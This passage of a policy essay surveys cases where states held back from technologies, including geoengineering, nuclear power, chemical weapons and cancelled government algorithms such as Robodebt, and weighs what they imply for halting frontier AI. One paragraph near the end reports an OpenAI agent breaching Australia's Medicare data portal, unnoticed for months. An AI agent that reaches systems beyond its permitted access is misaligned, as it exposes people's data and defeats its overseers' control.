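AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* used a stricter criterion than Maas, accepting only cases in which concern about harm to others was the reason for restraint. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking others and reading. Because every case had to involve this motive, the collection can show at most that concern for others sometimes outweighs a large incentive.

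Jeffrey Heninger investigated three cases for the project in 2023. The table gives AI Impacts' estimates.

| Technology | Value forgone | Gain to whoever could have acted | Main source of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | About $10 billion a year for a large country | Climate scientists and environmental groups |
| Nuclear power in the United States | Tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year, or more | Unclear, because much of the gain is better public health | Safety regulators |
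| Challenge trials of COVID-19 vaccines | $1 trillion to $10 trillion, and 100,000 to 1 million lives | Unclear for vaccine makers | Medical ethics boards |

The geoengineering study, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), concerns spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. This would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Until 2006, scientists had an informal taboo against publishing on the subject, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than 50 a year. But at the time of the study, environmental groups had helped stop both outdoor experiments proposed since 2010. Governments are unwilling to deploy the technology without such experiments, and one reason opponents give for blocking them is that nobody has shown the technology to be safe.

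AI Impacts' own figures make solar geoengineering a weaker example of restraint than it first appears. A large country would gain perhaps a hundredth or a thousandth of the global benefit, so a modest fear of side effects or of angering its neighbors could outweigh the gain. A government also loses little by waiting, because particles released into the atmosphere would begin to cool the planet within months or years and the worst damage from warming is still to come. AI Impacts is not surprised that nobody has deployed the technology. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* also disputes the size of the benefit, arguing that climate change has so far had only marginal consequences for human societies.

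The lack of research on cooling the climate is better evidence of restraint, since small experiments are cheap. But this restraint has started to weaken. In April 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons of sulfur dioxide over Mexico, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*. In May 2025 a British government agency announced about £57 million for such research, including small outdoor experiments.

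The estimated benefit of American nuclear power depends heavily on what reactors would replace. In its nuclear case study, AI Impacts supposes that the United States could build reactors as cheaply as South Korea does, at about a quarter of the American cost. Nuclear electricity would then cost about $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal power. Replacing coal for 20% of the country's electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours, would save $16 billion a year, and cleaner air would prevent about 20,000 deaths. Replacing natural gas instead would save almost no money and prevent about 2,000 deaths. By 2022 the country was getting twice as much electricity from gas as from coal.

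In a challenge trial, researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine instead of waiting for people to catch the disease. AI Impacts thinks such trials might have made COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month sooner. *Strategic and scientific contributions of human challenge trials for vaccine development* (Abo, Jamrozik and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons for doubt. Ordinary trials went quickly because the virus was spreading widely, while the results of the first challenge trial were not published until March 2022. Faster approval might have changed that, but small challenge trials can also mislead. One influenza vaccine appeared to be 60% effective in a trial with 22 people and 2% effective in a later one with 118.

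Medicine did not abandon challenge studies, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Abo and colleagues report that more than 15,000 people have taken part in them since 1980. A review of trials with more than 10,000 participants found 23 serious medical problems due to the infections and no deaths or permanent harm. Ethics boards had more reason for caution about COVID-19 trials than this record suggests, because the disease was new and had no reliable treatment when the debate began. They delayed the trials, but British researchers eventually ran some.

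AI Impacts attributes much of the restraint in these cases to social norms and regulators. It expects that a company that infected volunteers in defiance of medical ethics would have lost its standing among doctors and might not have survived. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because the public blames them if they approve something that goes wrong, but gives them little credit for approving something that works and rarely notices the benefits lost when they refuse. The benefit in the stopping rule is therefore small for a regulator even when the benefit to society is enormous. The German state that refused Kalkar its permit was in a similar position.

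Vaccine makers may not have been strongly tempted either. Pfizer and Moderna would probably have sold about as many doses if their vaccines had arrived two months later, so they had little to gain from taking a risk to finish sooner. This is a serious doubt, and the main one AI Impacts raises about its own cases. If nobody could capture most of the value, the cases show that institutions often pass up benefits to society, not that they give up things they badly want.

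### Abandoned nuclear weapons programs

Nuclear weapons are a better test of whether states resist temptation, because the state that builds them gets most of the military benefit. Maas counts between 31 and 38 programs that states undertook or considered, and notes that most ended. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. If his count includes all nine, between 71% and 76% of the programs did not produce a lasting arsenal.

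Some abandoned nuclear weapons programs were little more than studies, and others ended by force, as Iraq's did after the 1991 Gulf War. Only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons of their own, and only South Africa has given them up. Whether restraint looks common or rare therefore depends on how far a program must go before researchers count it.

Political scientists disagree about how much alliances, foreign pressure, cost and domestic politics each matter in explaining why states forgo nuclear weapons. Alliances reduce the need for a bomb, since a state under American protection can rely on American weapons. They also let the protector threaten to withdraw that protection. In the 1970s South Korea arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. The United States warned that the purchase would endanger the alliance and loans for a reactor, and South Korea cancelled it in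 1976.

The United States also pressed Israel and Pakistan to stop, but both went on to build weapons. Each faced hostile neighbors and had no ally it fully trusted to defend it, so it probably valued a bomb more than South Korea did. Studying only abandoned programs would leave out these failures and overstate how well pressure works. Studying sanctions can understate it, because the threat alone may deter some states. The political scientist Nicholas Miller has argued that states which depend heavily on the United States often avoid starting a program because they expect sanctions. The states that the United States does punish are then mostly those that were willing to endure sanctions.

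Sweden studied nuclear weapons for about two decades and renounced them in 1968 for several reasons. Its armed forces came to realize that bombs would take money from aircraft and other conventional weapons, the governing Social Democrats were divided, and officials expected some American help in a war with the Soviet Union. Opponents also argued that nuclear weapons would make Sweden a target.

Etel Solingen, another political scientist, puts more weight on how leaders stay in power. She argues that governments that depend on foreign trade and investment have more to lose from building a bomb than those that rely on economic isolation and nationalism. Brazil and Argentina fit this fairly well. Both had moved from military to civilian rule before they agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear sites. Their agreement also reduced each country's fear that the other would get a bomb first.

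Libya had the weakest program. It had bought uranium enrichment equipment on the black market but made little progress with it. In 2003 it gave up the program, mainly to escape sanctions and improve relations with the United States, which had just invaded Iraq.

South Africa gave up the most, since it had already built six nuclear bombs. It dismantled them around 1990, as Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola and the Cold War was ending. President F. W. de Klerk also wanted to end his country's isolation. Some historians suspect that the white government did not want a black majority government to inherit the bombs. If so, fear of who might control them contributed to the decision, although their military purpose was disappearing anyway.

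None of these states seems to have stopped mainly because it feared an accident with its own bombs. Danger mattered more because of how other countries reacted to it. The United States feared the spread of nuclear weapons, so it made a weapons program more costly for South Korea, much as safety regulators made reactors more costly for American utilities because of the danger.

### Why armies gave up chemical weapons

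Armies used poison gas on a huge scale in the First World War. Since then most of the strongest armies have avoided lethal gas in battle, and almost every country has joined the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons. Scholars disagree about whether this happened because people found gas uniquely horrible or because it was not much use.

The historian Bret Devereaux argues in *Collections* (2020), an essay on his blog ACOUP, that poison gas offers little to a modern army. Soldiers can be protected from it cheaply, since a good mask costs about $270 and a protective suit about $200, compared with about $700 for a rifle, but nothing they can wear will stop a one-ton bomb. An army also needs tons of gas to kill many people in the open. Even in the crowded Tokyo subway, about five liters of the nerve agent sarin killed only 12 people in 1995. Modern armies also try to win by moving quickly, and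 gas that lingers on the ground blocks the attacker's own advance.

The First World War offers some support for the view that states gave up gas because it was of little use. The Cato Institute reports that wounds from traditional weapons were 10 to 12 times as likely to be fatal as those from gas, and that most armies were happy to give gas up. Devereaux points out that the armies that used it later were mostly weak and fought poorly protected opponents. Iraq used it against Iranian troops in the 1980s, and the Syrian government used it mostly against civilians during the civil war.

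Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, argue that a taboo was essential in keeping states from using gas. Military experts never agreed that gas was useless, and they often judged it favorably. During the Second World War, the United States did not use it against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels, where Price and Tannenwald think it would have been extremely effective. Nor did the United States use lethal gas in Korea or Vietnam, where the enemy could not have replied in kind.

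They also describe how much the taboo depended on luck. In 1899 governments banned shells that spread poison gas, partly because no such shells existed and the ban seemed unimportant. After the First World War, chemical companies and gas warfare officers exaggerated the power of gas to win tariffs and funding, which frightened the public and led to new demands for a ban. At a conference in Washington in 1921 and 1922, American Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes pushed a ban through, although a committee of experts had advised treating gas like other weapons. That treaty never took effect, but its wording became the basis of the 1925 Geneva Protocol. These events should have made little difference if usefulness alone had decided whether states gave up gas.

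The Pacific war is the best evidence for the taboo, but it is not decisive, because until May 1945 Germany could have responded to American gas attacks on Japan by using gas in Europe. Price and Tannenwald reply that fear of retaliation does not explain why governments treated gas as a special threshold when they were already burning down each other's cities.

Devereaux's best evidence is that the United States, Russia, China and India all agreed to destroy their chemical weapons, but kept their nuclear weapons and refused to join the bans on landmines and cluster bombs. If moral feeling were the main reason, it is hard to see why, of these weapons, they gave up only the one their armies valued least. This argument is partly circular, since one sign that armies did not value gas is that they gave it up. But the low cost of protection against gas is independent evidence that it had little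 military value.

The two explanations also overlap. Armies were poorly prepared for gas warfare in 1939 partly because legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon, and a weapon is less useful when soldiers have not practiced with it. Devereaux himself counts lost diplomatic support and lower morale among the drawbacks of using gas, and both depend on people finding it repugnant. The low value of gas probably made the ban acceptable to strong armies, and the taboo then reduced that value further.

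Later wars support parts of both views. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, noted that both sides in Syria denied using chemical weapons, as one would expect if governments feared the stigma. Cross (2017), in *Long Ignored*, disputes the idea that such weapons have no place in modern conflict, pointing to their use against insurgents. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence agencies said that Russia was using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of trenches. Gas had become useful again in slow trench fighting, but Russia still denied using it.

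Each side's choice of cases favors its conclusion. Price and Tannenwald study chemical and nuclear weapons, which have the strongest taboos, so they say less about horrible weapons that never became taboo, such as flamethrowers. Devereaux concentrates on the strongest armies, which had good substitutes for gas. Many weaker states gave up landmines that were useful to them, but he discounts these decisions because some of those states expected little fighting or relied on American protection.

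Later events have supported his suspicion about landmines. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, they concluded that they might need these mines to defend their borders, even though the mines were as dangerous to civilians as before. All five left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026.

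Arms control has also weakened more generally. Uppsala University (2026) counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The timing suggests that states accepted limits more easily when the end of the Cold War had reduced their need for weapons, though they may also have finished negotiating the easiest agreements by 2000.

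## Why governments have cancelled their own AI systems

Governments have abandoned some AI systems, along with simpler programs that match records or score people. Both resemble frontier AI more than gas or reactors do, but most were small tools that one agency used for one task.

### The 61 cancelled systems

In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab in Cardiff identified 61 automated decision systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. They counted any technical system that helps or replaces human decision-making, whether or not it used machine learning. They gathered their cases between February and September 2020, before today's chatbots existed.

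To find cases, they asked researchers and campaign groups for examples and searched news reports, government documents and websites. They wrote a short account of each case, listed the factors that seemed to contribute to the decision, and counted how often each factor appeared. Cases had an average of 2.4 factors.

| Factor | Cases | Share of the 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials doubted that the system was effective | 31 | 51% |
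| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Officials' concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 | 10% |
| Other | 5 | 8% |
| The company withdrew the system | 3 | 5% |

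Doubts about effectiveness were more than twice as common as officials' own concerns about privacy or bias. This seems to support the view that governments mostly abandon what does not work. But when a system makes decisions about people, the same errors can make it both useless and harmful. Michigan's software for detecting unemployment fraud wrongly accused thousands of people, some of whom went bankrupt or lost their homes. A version that accused only the guilty would have been both safer and better at finding fraud. Asking whether a government would have kept a safe version therefore can't show whether it objected to the harm or the ineffectiveness. The same problem arises with germ weapons that spread unpredictably.

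The count for legal action is also hard to interpret. Nine of the 19 cases were city council votes to ban facial recognition or predictive policing. The other ten were legal challenges, eight of which had succeeded by the time of the study.

Redden and colleagues acknowledge that they often could not tell how much a factor such as media coverage had influenced a decision. They also did not compare the cancelled systems with ones that agencies kept. Most governments did not publish lists of their automated systems, so nobody knew how many there were, or how many had survived similar doubts and protests. The researchers asked campaign groups for examples, so they may have heard more about systems that campaigners had fought.

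Public bodies had already put 31 of the systems into use. Eighteen of those ended because of a government review or a legal challenge. Agencies stopped nine others after a pilot and three during development. The German state of Baden-Württemberg, for example, piloted predictive policing software for four years, commissioned an outside review, and decided not to adopt it.

The remaining 18 cases were bans or moratoria, many of them on facial recognition, that Redden and colleagues classified as coming before any use. A government that bans something it has never used is showing restraint rather than abandoning a technology. But the researchers warn that some police forces may already have tried commercial tools such as Clearview AI, which matches faces against photographs collected from the internet.

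Critics of facial recognition have two main objections, and more accurate software would answer only one of them. The first is that the software misidentified women and people of color far more often than white men, as researchers had found. The second is that the police can use it to track people, which greater accuracy would make easier.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, one of the 61 cases, shows how long a government can continue a harmful system when it wants the expected savings. The scheme began in 2015 and was meant to recover welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office had only the total each employer had paid the person over a longer period, often a year. If the person did not explain a discrepancy, the system divided that total evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

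Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and lives on benefits for the second half. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, that income is A$500 per fortnight. The system would count A$500 of earnings in every fortnight on benefits, although the student earned nothing then.

The government had reason to know from the start that Robodebt was unlawful. *Justice for Robodebt* (Greggery, 2023), written by senior counsel assisting the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, recounts that a government lawyer advised in 2014 that the law required officials to use actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 officials told the responsible minister that the plan would need new legislation. Within days they drafted a proposal stating that it would not, and a cabinet committee approved the plan in March. The government was trying to balance the budget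 and could not pass laws through the Senate without votes from outside its coalition.

By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism. An ombudsman and the Senate held inquiries, an employee warned the head of the department that her message to staff was misleading, and many people challenged their debts before a tribunal. Two mothers later told the commission that their sons had killed themselves after the scheme raised debts against them. The government kept the scheme running for almost three more years. Greggery describes how senior officials misled the ombudsman and then cited the resulting report to defend the scheme.

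A second legal challenge ended Robodebt. The first came in early 2019, when Madeleine Masterton, a student, asked the Federal Court to rule on the scheme. In March a government solicitor advised that she had a "very good" chance of winning, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022). The department then reduced her debt to zero, which left the court with little to decide. An interview published by the University of Sydney (2023) describes this as gaming the challenge. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, took her case further, and the government's solicitor-general advised that the scheme was unlawful. In November 2019, two weeks before the court was due to consider her case, the government promised to stop raising debts based only on averaged income, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Two weeks before legal challenge Australian Government rewinds robo-debt* (2019).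 It then conceded the case.

The scheme affected almost 400,000 people. In June 2026 a judge approved another A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 of them. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

Harm alone clearly did not end Robodebt, because ministers and senior officials had heard about the harm for years while the scheme continued. Its illegality was very probably the deciding reason. If Parliament had changed the law to allow averaging, the government might have kept the scheme much longer. But people could go to court only because the scheme had harmed them, so the harm eventually led, through the courts, to a cost the government could not avoid.

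Robodebt was also much less useful than the government believed. The summary of *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to the "unreality of its projected savings." The case shows that expected savings were enough to outweigh known harm to people with little political influence, but it is not an example of a government keeping a harmful system that worked.

Australia did not give up automation after Robodebt. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government services and a body to audit them.

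Lawsuits also helped end similar systems elsewhere. Redden and colleagues report that Michigan used its fraud software for two years despite known problems, and apparently stopped because of a federal lawsuit and pressure from the federal government. In 2020, a Dutch court ruled that a system for detecting welfare fraud violated human rights.

### A facial recognition ban in New Orleans

Unlike Australia, New Orleans rejected a tool because of the harm it might do, even though the police wanted it. In December 2020, soon after Redden and colleagues finished collecting cases, the city council banned police from using facial recognition and several other surveillance technologies. According to the privacy group EPIC (2022), the police had just admitted hiding their use of facial recognition from the council for years.

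The ban lasted 19 months. In July 2022 the New Orleans council voted 4–2 to let police request facial recognition when investigating violent crimes (Police Magazine, 2022). The city had led the country in murders for the first half of that year. The objections to the technology were much the same as in 2020, but violent crime had made it seem more useful. A coalition that included EPIC disputed that benefit, arguing that nobody had shown such tools reduced crime.

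Security Sales & Integration's *New Orleans Reverses Facial Recognition Ban Amid Rising Murder Rate* describes the city as the latest of several places to reverse or relax such a ban. The reversal resembles the return to nuclear power when energy became scarce, although one city's example can't show how often such bans fail.

The police did not follow the new rules either. The council had allowed facial recognition only as a last resort, but according to Bolts, The Washington Post revealed in May 2025 that officers had been receiving live alerts from Project NOLA, a nonprofit with its own network of cameras. The police chief had suspended the alerts, but the cameras then helped in a search for ten men who had escaped from jail. ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* reports that the chief also supported a live system run by the city itself.

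A New Orleans council member proposed legalizing live facial recognition but withdrew the plan in August 2025 for further study, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). Emails obtained by a privacy researcher indicate that officers were still sending photographs of suspects to Project NOLA that November. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, considers this a violation of city law. In December 2025, the live alerts were still suspended and the 2022 rules were still in force, according to Biometric Update.

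### More recent cases

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, studied why organizations abandon AI systems, using two sets of cases. The first came from a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI and other algorithms. They searched its 2,109 entries for responses such as "termination" or "withdrawal" and removed cases in which nobody had abandoned an AI system. This left 91 cases from 2016 to 2025, involving companies and governments. For the second set, they surveyed people who commission, build or oversee AI systems. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned projects, most of which had never reached the public.

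The study gives two different counts for some factors, which the table shows as ranges.

| Factor | Incident database (91 cases) | Survey (12 abandoned projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns, such as bias or loss of privacy | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or protest from users, staff or the public | 45–48 | 6 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37–38 | 1 |
| Technical problems, including poor performance | 23–26 | 11 |
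| Lack of money, expertise, computing power or time | 4 | 6 |
| Changed priorities or other problems within the organization | 3–10 | 8 |

Harm appears to be the main reason for cancellation in the database and a minor one in the survey. Much of the difference comes from how the cases were found. People add a system to the database because it has caused harm or controversy, so nearly every case there involves ethical concerns. The survey included projects that failed quietly, but its 12 cases are too few to show how common each reason is.

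Only about 4% of the entries in the database led to a system being abandoned. The true share may be higher, since some entries do not involve AI and others may omit what happened later. Even so, public controversy seems to end an AI system only rarely.

Organizations also bring cancelled systems back. Chappidi and Singh mention Malta, which stopped a video surveillance program and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. Several people in the survey expected their organizations to try again given more time or staff.

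Governments have recently cancelled AI systems for different reasons. By January 2025, Britain's welfare department had dropped at least six AI prototypes, including tools meant to help job center staff and speed up disability payments. Officials cited the difficulty of making such tools reliable enough for wide use, which is a problem of usefulness rather than danger.

In July 2026 Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, scrapped a plan for digital identity cards. Many people feared that the cards, though not an AI system, would increase surveillance, and nearly three million signed a petition against them. The plan would have cost £1.8 billion over three years, and the government said it would use the savings to lower electricity bills, according to SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026). Fear of surveillance, the cost and the change of leader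 all made cancellation more likely, so it is hard to say which was decisive. Britain had ended an earlier identity card program in 2011, but a later government revived the idea.

The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) argues that too many American state leaders accept claims about the benefits of AI and move straight to how to introduce it, without asking whether they should use it at all.

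### Why small tools are weak evidence about frontier AI

The harm these systems caused helped to end many of them, often because a court, a city council or public protest forced officials to take it seriously. But agencies usually gave up little by cancelling them. Michigan went back to having staff assess suspected fraud, and police without facial recognition could still investigate crimes in other ways. Leaving a contract could be harder. After its automated welfare system failed, Indiana fought a long and expensive court battle with the contractor.

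A government would give up much more by abandoning frontier AI than by cancelling a single-purpose tool. A general-purpose model can do many jobs, so there may be no single substitute for it. The government might also fear that a rival would gain a military or economic lead, which a city that bans facial recognition has little reason to fear. When an agency stops using a tool, the developer can still sell it elsewhere. Clearview AI stopped offering its service in Canada in 2020 during an investigation by privacy regulators, but continued to sell it in the United States. The private firms that develop frontier models could likewise keep working on them after losing a government customer.

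These cases are also weak evidence that governments would ignore the dangers of frontier AI. Robodebt did terrible harm to some people, but it did not threaten the officials who ran it or the country as a whole. A government might act much faster against a danger that did. It might also have to, because the courts stopped Robodebt only after more than four years, when its victims could still sue and be repaid, and that might not be possible after a disaster caused by frontier AI.

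## What the record implies for frontier AI

People who doubt that governments will ever halt frontier AI often appeal to history. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. States have rarely ended a useful and affordable technology only because it was dangerous.
2. Frontier AI is useful, and private firms pay for most of it.
3. Frontier AI is similar enough to past technologies for their history to be a guide.
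4. Danger alone is therefore unlikely to make states stop it.

The historical record supports fairly well the premise that states abandon technologies because they are costly or useless rather than because they are dangerous. The best counterexamples are Germany's exit from nuclear power, the end of the DEEP VZN virus-hunting program and the American ban on funding gain-of-function research, but in each case the state could manage without the technology or doubted its value.

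But most of the cancelled programs were failing for reasons other than danger, so they provide little evidence of how a state would treat a successful technology that it feared.

### How useful and profitable frontier AI is

Many people use frontier AI, and businesses pay for it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users soon afterward, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had 11,900 business customers that each brought in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026).

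Whether frontier AI is profitable depends on the company. The figures for Anthropic come from Tully and from Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), and those for OpenAI come from Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
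| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Cash flow | Gained about $3.5 billion in the first half of 2026 | Expects to use up $45 billion in 2026 |
| Valuation | $1.4 trillion on the stock market | $1.25 trillion, sought from private investors |

Both operating losses include pay in company shares. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) gives a smaller loss for OpenAI, $10.9 billion, which probably excludes that pay.

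Anthropic is close to making money. It had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then slipped into a loss mainly because it had to buy expensive computing power at short notice. Excluding share-based pay and a large charitable charge, its third-quarter profit was 15% of revenue. OpenAI is much further from making money. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI also forecasts that its revenue will triple that year to about $105 billion, but its forecasts deserve some caution, because in October it put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

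The companies that build data centers invest the largest sums. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX planned to invest up to $828 billion in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026). For comparison, the United States spends about $1 trillion a year on defense.

By late October, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, as Stanciuc reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026), an article for The Next Web. About $1.3 trillion of this is for leases, some lasting 30 years, and part of the rest is unrelated to data centers.

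The spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, which means they spend more on buildings and equipment than their operations bring in. They can still report a profit because accountants spread the cost of a building over many years, and both remain among the most profitable companies in the world.

Their AI investments are already producing some income. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants' $724 Billion AI Bill Sparks Investor Worry* (2026) reports that Alphabet's cloud computing revenue grew 82%. But some cloud customers are AI developers, which may be unable to pay if their own sales fall short. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion. That annual rate is about an eighth of what the five companies are investing this year, although data centers last several years and also serve other customers.

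Customers clearly value frontier AI, but most of the profit needed to justify the investment is still only expected. If it doesn't arrive, firms may cut back simply because the technology costs too much. The research firm Gartner has warned that much of the spending may never pay off. A crash would probably slow development without ending it, because the trained models would still exist and others could buy the data centers cheaply.

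The commitments also make it harder for a government to stop. Anthropic has signed contracts for computing power worth $630 billion, and it must pay 70% of that whether or not it uses the capacity. A halt would not save that 70%, so the expense gives little reason to stop. Shareholders would also lose money. On October 30, companies in the Nasdaq 100 stock index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because investors worried about AI spending. A government that banned further development could expect a much larger fall, and many voters hold these shares in their retirement savings. Contractors protected the Clinch River breeder reactor because they would lose work if it ended, and far more people have a stake in AI.

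### What governments could restrict

Congress can end a weapons program by refusing to pay for it, and the Pentagon cancelled weapons most often when its budget was falling. No government can end frontier AI this way, because firms and their customers pay for it. In February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but the company's revenue still rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $17 billion in the third.

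Governments can also restrict private technologies by requiring licenses. They could require one to train or release an AI model above some level of ability, as they do to operate a reactor. The German state that blocked the Kalkar breeder reactor had paid for little of the plant, but the project could not go ahead without the state's permit.

Chips are another point of control, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. The United States has limited their export to China since 2022. Its main aim was to slow a rival, so the controls are poor evidence that governments will restrict AI because of its dangers to everyone. Trump loosened the policy in December 2025, when he said Nvidia could sell one of its more powerful chips to China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Controls on chips also weaken with time, because developers keep finding ways to build equally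 capable systems with less computing power.

A large data center can use as much electricity as a city, so officials can limit AI by refusing grid connections or building permits. When a town refuses, the developer usually builds elsewhere, but a national government could cap how much is built nationwide.

These measures could slow development or stop it within one country. The United States has more power over the technology than most countries because many of the leading developers and chip designers are American. A smaller country could ban frontier AI at home with almost no effect on how dangerous the technology becomes.

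### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

Governments mostly promoted frontier AI in these two years. When they responded to its dangers, they tried to repair the technology or narrow its use, and no major government moved to abandon it.

The Trump administration has been the most enthusiastic about AI. At the United Nations in September 2026, Trump promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in (Stan 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). A week later he signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House 2026, *Fact Sheet*). He then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In November he said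 he was "100 percent in favor" of the technology (Previty 2026, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*).

The administration has also taken a small step toward restoring oversight. Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes an agreement between Trump and the leaders of AI companies that includes internal and external reviews. California had gone further in September 2025 with a law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

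The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a clearer sign of how much the government wants AI. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a federal district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech, but that a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (Nolan, 2026).

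In this dispute, the developer wanted to restrict how its technology was used, and the government punished the company. The government gave up a supplier because it wanted to use the technology more freely, so the case counts as promotion of the technology, even though federal agencies were told to stop using a leading model.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of this until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable," according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government's plan for stricter rules is an attempt to fix the problem, like the US Navy's safety program after the loss of the submarine Thresher. But the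 Medicare breach did little damage, so the comparison is limited and the case is a weak test of what Australia would give up.

On December 2, 2026, the European Union began to apply a ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The law that added this ban also postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

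The ban on nudification apps supports the view that states give up what they don't need. These apps do obvious harm and have almost no legitimate use, and European governments had never promoted them. The EU delayed the high-risk rules, which cover systems that employers, banks and public agencies want to use.

China is promoting AI while planning new safety rules for it. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030. In November 2026 its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (Qiushi, 2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself,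 could threaten human survival.

An essay in a party journal suggests that at least some people close to the leadership take the danger seriously, even though it isn't policy. It could also make an agreement with the United States easier to imagine, but Trump's public statements make one seem less likely.

### How well the old cases carry over

The two main collections of cases in which states held back from a technology were partly meant to inform decisions about AI. Neither compiler thinks the cases apply easily to AI.

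Maas argued in *Paths Untaken* that the history of restraint should make people less pessimistic about holding back advanced AI. But he thought several features that seem to have helped states hold back in the past were weaker or missing in AI. The older technologies often took a long time to develop, offered an uncertain reward, and produced nothing profitable to sell along the way. A single institution often controlled the work, and the public sometimes disliked it. He added that AI lacks many of the features that made it possible to ban certain weapons by agreement. He saw restraint as a backup strategy, and in 2022 he had not decided whether it was desirable.

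Events since then have mostly strengthened his doubts. Developers now earn billions of dollars from each generation of models while they work on the next, and several firms in at least two rival countries compete to build them. Public dislike of AI, however, seems to have grown, which weakens his doubts somewhat.

AI Impacts expects social norms to carry over to AI best. It argues that the world would be much safer if people saw building AI in defiance of regulations as being as villainous as building a reactor without permission, but it gives reasons this may not happen. The taboo on geoengineering worked by keeping scientists away from a young field, while AI already has a large body of research and many people who have built careers on it. Regulators would also find limits on AI harder to enforce than limits on nuclear power. Anyone can see that a company is building a nuclear plant, but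 a data center training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine.

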